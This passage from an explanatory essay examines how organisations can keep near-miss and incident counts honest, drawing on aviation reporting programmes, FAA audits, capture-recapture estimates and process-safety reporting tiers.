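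In June 2024 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a committee of the US Congress that a third of the individual performance element in senior executives' bonuses would depend on their work on cybersecurity. The bonus is tied to security in general rather than to a low number of AI incidents, and a board committee judges each executive's work, so relabelling one incident would not automatically earn anybody money. Senior executives also control budgets and can remove hazards, the condition under which Holmstrom and Milgrom's model most strongly supports rewards. However, the board committee still depends largely on what the company tells it, and a security team may hesitate to send an executive bad news that could reduce their bonus.

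These examples show where AI teams have a reason to keep a count low, but none shows whether the incentive changed what anyone reported. The evidence from building sites and factories is only a rough guide, because an engineer who reports an incident has not usually been injured and the system may have logged the event anyway. Those logs would make the effect easier to measure. An independent team could search a sample of them for incidents and compare the share that staff had reported before and after the company tied a bonus or a launch to the incident count.

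## How can an organisation keep a near-miss count honest?

An independent search of the logs would show how many incidents staff had left out, but not whether they had mislabelled or invented others. Most remedies likewise protect only one term of the count identity, so an organisation first has to work out which term is inaccurate.

### Reporting to an agency that cannot punish

An American pilot who drifts off an assigned altitude can report the mistake to NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences. The FAA, which does, started a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. That August it agreed that NASA would receive the reports, because it expected people to be more open with an outsider. NASA designed the Aviation Safety Reporting System to collect them and still runs it. Controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can also use it.

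According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), each form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details, which NASA's staff can use to ask for more information. They stamp the strip, send it back without keeping a copy, and delete anything else that could identify the people involved. But NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached.

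The stamped strip also protects the pilot. If the FAA hears about the incident from somebody else, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the licence if the pilot can prove that the report went to NASA within 10 days. The violation must also have been inadvertent and involved no crime, accident or sign of incompetence, and the FAA must have found no other violation by that pilot in the previous five years.

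A pilot therefore gains most by reporting a mistake that somebody else probably noticed, so the reports probably overrepresent such mistakes. The reports can reveal hazards to fix, but they are a poor basis for estimating an incident rate because NASA does not know how many incidents went unreported.

Making reports easier to file may also help, although the evidence is weak. Occupational Health & Safety cites a study in which a manufacturing site with online near-miss reporting had a 78% lower recordable accident rate than one with paper forms. But over three years, the online site's rate had fallen only about 4% more than the paper site's, so most of the gap probably existed already.

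### What happened when controllers could report without penalty

In July 2008 the FAA began a similar programme for air traffic controllers, the Air Traffic Safety Action Program (ATSAP), which reached every facility by October 2010. Controllers file reports online, and analysts remove their names. A committee with one member each from FAA management, the controllers' union and the FAA's safety oversight office then decides whether to accept the report. If it does, the FAA cannot discipline the controller for the event. The programme doesn't cover gross negligence or crimes.

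Recorded operational errors, in which a controller lets aircraft get too close to each other, had been fairly stable for several years but rose by 53% between the 2009 and 2010 fiscal years, from 1,234 to 1,887. The FAA attributed most of the rise to better reporting. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (2013) found other causes and could quantify two of them.

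| Source of the increase | Additional errors |
|---|---|
| High-altitude control centres, which had long used automatic detection | 136 |
| Southern California landings that the FAA reclassified as errors | 147 |
| Everything else | 370 |
| Total | 653 |

Controllers' willingness to report should have made little difference at the high-altitude centres, yet the count there rose by 39%. The approach facility in Southern California had a waiver that let aircraft land side by side with less than the normal spacing. The FAA's oversight office withdrew the waiver as unsafe and counted landings made under it as errors.

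If errors at the remaining facilities also rose by 39%, they would account for about 340 of the other 370, leaving about 30 that better reporting could explain. If errors there didn't rise, better reporting could explain up to 370, or 57% of the total increase. New replay tools and stricter checks on how pilots repeated instructions probably contributed as well. Moderate and severe errors, which are harder to overlook, rose by 36% per million flights. This is evidence of a real increase, unless many of the reclassified landings fell into those categories.

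The auditors could not narrow the range because the FAA had no reliable figure for how many errors had occurred. It had installed automatic detection at airports and approach facilities, but its staff investigated an alert only if the aircraft had kept less than 70% of the required distance. Controllers also filed confidential reports, but the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Long Term Success of ATSAP Will Require Improvements in Oversight* (2012) found that about half of the events in those reports were missing from the official database. The committees did not ask the facilities about these events, because that would have revealed controllers' mistakes to their managers.

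In fiscal 2011 there were about 5,300 such reports, compared with 1,895 official errors. If a fifth of the reports described separate operational errors, including those errors would have raised the official count by more than half.

Protecting controllers also made it harder to correct poor performance. The committees assigned retraining in only 1.3% of cases. In another case, a trainee with eight days' experience of working a position alone let a light aircraft come dangerously close to a Boeing 737. The trainee's manager asked for more training, but the committee refused because the trainee had no history of poor performance. The auditors worried that people would see the programme as an amnesty.

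In *Increased ATSAP reporting marks giant step forward for safety*, the controllers' union NATCA says that no other safety programme had found and fixed more problems since 2008. The auditors also cite successes. For example, the FAA changed its procedures nationwide after reports that controllers in Chicago had trouble communicating that a runway was shorter than usual. The FAA could make that improvement without knowing how many similar mistakes had gone unreported.

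### Estimating the share that people report

The FAA told the auditors that automatic detection caught the vast majority of errors. The auditors replied that they knew of no attempt to compare its alerts with the confidential reports. Such a comparison could have produced an estimate of how many errors both sources missed, by the capture–recapture method that Kreshpaj and colleagues used for injuries in Sweden.

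Suppose workers on a site report 60 near misses in a year. An independent auditor, who hasn't seen the reports, finds 40, of which 24 are also among the 60. If the auditor's 40 are a fair sample, workers reported 24 out of 40, or 60%, of all near misses. Their 60 reports are then 60% of the total, so about 100 near misses occurred:

$$\text{total events} \approx \frac{\text{reported} \times \text{found by the audit}}{\text{found in both}} = \frac{60 \times 40}{24} = 100$$

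Of the 100, 24 are in both records, 36 only in the reports, 16 only in the audit and 24 in neither. The table repeats the calculation for the following year.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses that workers reported | 60 | 35 |
| Near misses that the audit found | 40 | 40 |
| Near misses in both | 24 | 14 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 100 |
| Estimated reporting share | 60% | 35% |

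The audit suggests that about as many near misses happened as before, but that workers had stopped reporting many of them. A manager who saw only the reports would think that near misses had fallen by 42%.

With only 40 audited events, the estimates are rough. The 95% interval for the reporting share is about 45% to 74% in the first year and 22% to 50% in the second. Even so, if the share had not changed, chance would produce a gap this large only about one time in 40.

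Like the Swedish estimate, this one assumes that the two sources are independent, which is often untrue because some events are easier to notice than others. Suppose the site had 200 near misses, 100 in the open yard and 100 inside tanks where nobody else could see them. If workers report 60 of the yard events and none of the tank events, and the auditor looks only in the yard, the formula still gives a total of 100 and a reporting share of 60%, but the true share is 30%. When both sources tend to catch the same events, reporting looks more complete than it is. If the auditor instead concentrates on crews that rarely report, the overlap will be too small, and reporting will look worse than it is.

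Boden's *Capture-Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* shows how much this can matter. He compared California employers' answers to a federal injury survey with workers' compensation records for 2007 and 2008, counting only injuries that led to at least four days away from work. He then varied the assumed odds ratio. A ratio of 3 means the odds of an injury appearing in the survey are three times as high if it is in the compensation records.

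| Assumed odds ratio | Share of injuries in the survey | Share in compensation records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent sources) | 42–49% | 77–78% |
| 2 | About 5 points lower | 8–9 points lower |
| 3 | About 9 points lower | 14–16 points lower |
| 5 | About a third | About half |

Boden thinks the sources almost certainly overlap too much, because the same employee may fill in both forms and an injury the worker never mentions will rarely appear in either. Adjusting for details such as workers' ages and the type of injury changed his estimates by less than two points. But no such adjustment can recover injuries that employers never heard about, because they are in neither set of records.

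Two sources alone can't show how strongly they depend on each other, so *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three. On a building site, the third could be an anonymous survey of workers. It might pick up events that both the foreman and the auditor missed, although all three sources can still miss the same events.

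An estimate can still show a trend if the dependence stays the same from year to year, but a bonus could change that dependence. If crews hide near misses from the auditor as well as from their managers, the estimated reporting share will fall less than the true share.

Errors in matching the records can also distort the estimate. If the auditor in the example failed to match four of the 24 shared events, the estimated total would rise from 100 to 120. Anonymity makes such errors more likely. One manager asked for the confidential reports about errors at his facility, but the times and controllers' positions had been removed, so he could not use them for any significant analysis. An outside body could match the records before removing the identifying details.

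### Planting test events

A safety team can avoid the independence assumption by planting harmless fake hazards and counting how many of them workers report. Over a year it might leave 50 around a site, such as an unlabelled drum of water or a spare ladder with an expired inspection tag. If workers report 30 of them, the estimated reporting share is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 46% to 72%. If they also report 60 real near misses of a similar kind, about 100 probably occurred.

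Many companies already send staff fake phishing emails and count the reports. A similar test for near misses at work is a reasonable idea, but nobody seems to have published a trial of one, so there isn't much evidence for it.

Planted hazards measure whether people notice a problem and bother to report it, but reporting one doesn't require anyone to admit having caused it. A worker might report an unlabelled drum immediately and still say nothing after nearly reversing a forklift into a colleague. The test would then overestimate the reporting share for the events people are most afraid to report.

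Workers may recognise hazards that the safety team has planted to test reporting. A manager whose bonus depends on the test result also has a reason to tell the crew where the planted hazards are. The safety team should therefore keep the result out of pay decisions.

### Checking how events are classified

After managers at Dallas–Fort Worth misclassified controllers' errors, the FAA stopped letting facilities investigate themselves. In January 2012 it gave the investigations to three regional offices, whose reviewers had less reason to protect any one facility's record.

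But the offices had only 16 investigators to do work that at least 300 people had previously done part-time. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General, the FAA expected automatic detection to add 600 to 900 reports a day once the offices reviewed all the data. Even if all 16 investigators worked every day, each would have 38 to 56 extra reports a day, which leaves about 9 to 13 minutes per report in an eight-hour day. Managers at 15 of the 25 facilities the auditors visited doubted that the offices had enough staff or local knowledge. The FAA planned to hire more people.

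Auditing borderline cases takes much less work. Suppose a company has classified 1,000 injuries as first aid, of which 100 were borderline, and 20 of those 100 were really recordable, with no mistakes among the other 900. An auditor would find one mistake on average by checking 50 files at random, but about 10 by checking 50 of the borderline files. Occupational Health & Safety suggests comparing first-aid logs and clinic referrals with the official record, which would help to find such cases. The auditor should also check borderline cases that the company did count, to see whether the mistakes go in both directions. The auditor could test the reviewers by adding some invented files with clear right answers.

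A change in definition can change the count even when outsiders review it. In August 2011 a disabled airliner at Charlotte stood partly inside the protected area around a runway while 157 flights took off or landed. The FAA first recorded 157 runway incursions, then decided that there had been none, because safety had not suffered. If it had kept them, total operational errors for fiscal 2011 would have been about 9% higher than for fiscal 2010 instead of almost unchanged. Both decisions can be defended, but together with the Southern California landings they made the two years hard to compare. An organisation that changes a definition can avoid this problem by publishing the count under both versions for a year.

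### Defining events by what physically happened

A leak's weight is harder to dispute than its seriousness. *Recommended Practice 754*, published by the American Petroleum Institute, the US oil and gas industry's trade body, sorts safety events at refineries and chemical plants into four tiers. The first two cover material that escapes from its tank, pipe or other container, and companies can report them publicly. Tiers 3 and 4 are for use inside each plant. According to the institute, Tier 3 includes exceeding safe operating limits and events that trigger a safety system. As at Texas City, an injury rate would miss both if nobody was hurt.

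The American Petroleum Institute's *Guide to Reporting Process Safety Events* (2022) gives the criteria for the first two tiers. An event needs to meet only one criterion. The table shows some examples.

| Result of the escape | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Injury to a worker | Death or days away from work | Other recordable injury |
| Direct cost of fire or explosion damage | $100,000 or more | $2,500 or more |
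| Flammable gas released outdoors within an hour | 500 kg or more | 50 kg or more |
| Flammable gas released indoors within an hour | 50 kg or more | 25 kg or more |

An auditor can check the release figures against pressure readings, tank levels and valve records, which is harder to do with a judgement that a leak was minor. But some room for gaming remains. If an employer gives a burned worker light duties the next day, a Tier 1 event may become Tier 2. Direct cost leaves out lost production and fines, so a small fire that closes a plant for a week may count as costing less than $100,000. An outdoor leak of 400 kg an hour stays below the threshold of 500 kg in any hour, so it could release 9.6 tonnes in a day and remain Tier 2 unless it had some other serious result.

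Keeping Tier 3 counts inside the plant seems sensible, because Tier 3 events are the most useful early warnings and would be easy to suppress if customers used them to compare companies. But it also prevents outsiders from seeing whether anyone responds to these events.

### Rewarding repairs instead of reports

A manager who stops rewarding the number of near-miss reports removes the main reason to invent them. Occupational Health & Safety suggests instead measuring what happens after a report, such as how long it takes somebody to acknowledge it, the share of reports assigned to a named person within 48 hours, the share of fixes that somebody has verified, and how often the same hazard returns. If a company wants only one figure, the magazine recommends the share of reports that lead to a documented change in hazard controls.

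These measures can be gamed too. A worker could invent a cable across a walkway and report it as already removed, which would earn a perfect score for a same-day fix with no repeat. Supervisors could improve their closure times by fixing easy hazards such as cables and leaving a corroded valve that can only be replaced during a plant shutdown. They could also record a warning sign as a change in control, or describe a returning hazard in different words so that it doesn't count as a repeat.

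Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. Someone from outside the team could visit a random sample of hazards a few months after they were closed and ask for before-and-after photographs of each fix. The company could also report separately on hazards that could kill somebody, so that a large number of minor fixes, such as tidying walkways, doesn't hide a failure to repair a dangerous valve.

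A ratio can have the same weakness. From 2011 the FAA aimed for no more than 20 in every 1,000 losses of separation to be high-risk. Suppose it recorded 2,000 losses, 49 of them high-risk. That is 24.5 per 1,000, the actual rate that year. If controllers then reported 500 more minor losses, the rate would fall to 19.6 and meet the target without any change in risk. The target at least encourages people to report minor losses, but this effect makes the ratio a poor measure of safety.

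### The case for keeping some incentives

Removing every reward and penalty could leave a count that nobody acts on. On 29 January 2025, a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board found records of 15,214 close encounters between airliners and helicopters there from October 2021 to December 2024. In 85 of them, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically (Michigan Public, 2025).

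FlightGlobal quotes the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, as saying that the figures came from a voluntary reporting system that the FAA could have used at any time. However, 15,214 works out at 390 a month, which is also the average the NTSB (2026) later gave for an FAA system that uses aircraft positions. The count was therefore probably automatic, and if so, nobody could have reduced it by not reporting incidents.

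The 390 were encounters within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. Another system recorded about 66 a month within 1,000 feet and about six a month within 500 feet. The NTSB found that "close encounter" had no standard definition and that the people who needed the data often didn't know about it. Its probable cause for the accident included the FAA's failure to regularly review the available data.

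Such data look more alarming after a collision than before one, and a fair test would count the other airports that had similar figures and no accident. But even a correct count could not help while nobody had to respond to it. The FAA could make a named official explain every quarter what the agency had done about the closest encounters. The official would be answerable for the response and would have no reason to want fewer reports.

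A reward for a low count is also less risky when a machine does the counting. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a bonus works better when concealment is difficult, and a controller can't easily remove an encounter from radar data. Somebody independent would still have to control the definition of a near miss, because managers could lower the count by including only encounters within 500 feet instead of one nautical mile.

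### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Term it protects or measures | Main costs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential reports to an outside body | Reporting share | Staff to process reports; limits on discipline and retraining | Cannot provide a rate |
| Independent audit, matched with reports | Reporting share | Many hours of observation and matching | Misses events that both sources miss |
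| Planted test events | Reporting share | Staff time; possible loss of trust | Doesn't test whether people admit their own mistakes |
| Outside reviewers | Classified share | Salaries; less local knowledge | Backlogs |
| Audit of borderline cases | Classified share | A few days' work | Misses events without a file |
| Physical thresholds | Classified share | Instruments and record-keeping | Events just below a threshold |
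| Verified repairs | Invented reports | Repeat visits to the site | Favours easy repairs |

An audit of 50 borderline injuries takes about 25 hours at half an hour a file. An independent audit of near misses takes far longer. An observer who noticed everything would have to watch about 40% of a site's work over the year to find 40 of its 100 near misses. Cameras, vehicle sensors or existing machine logs could reduce that time considerably, although workers may see them as surveillance.

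Small companies could share an outside reporting body, as airlines and private pilots share NASA's, and divide the cost. Keeping reports anonymous would be harder for them, because on a site with a dozen workers and one crane, a report about the crane identifies its driver even after the name is removed.
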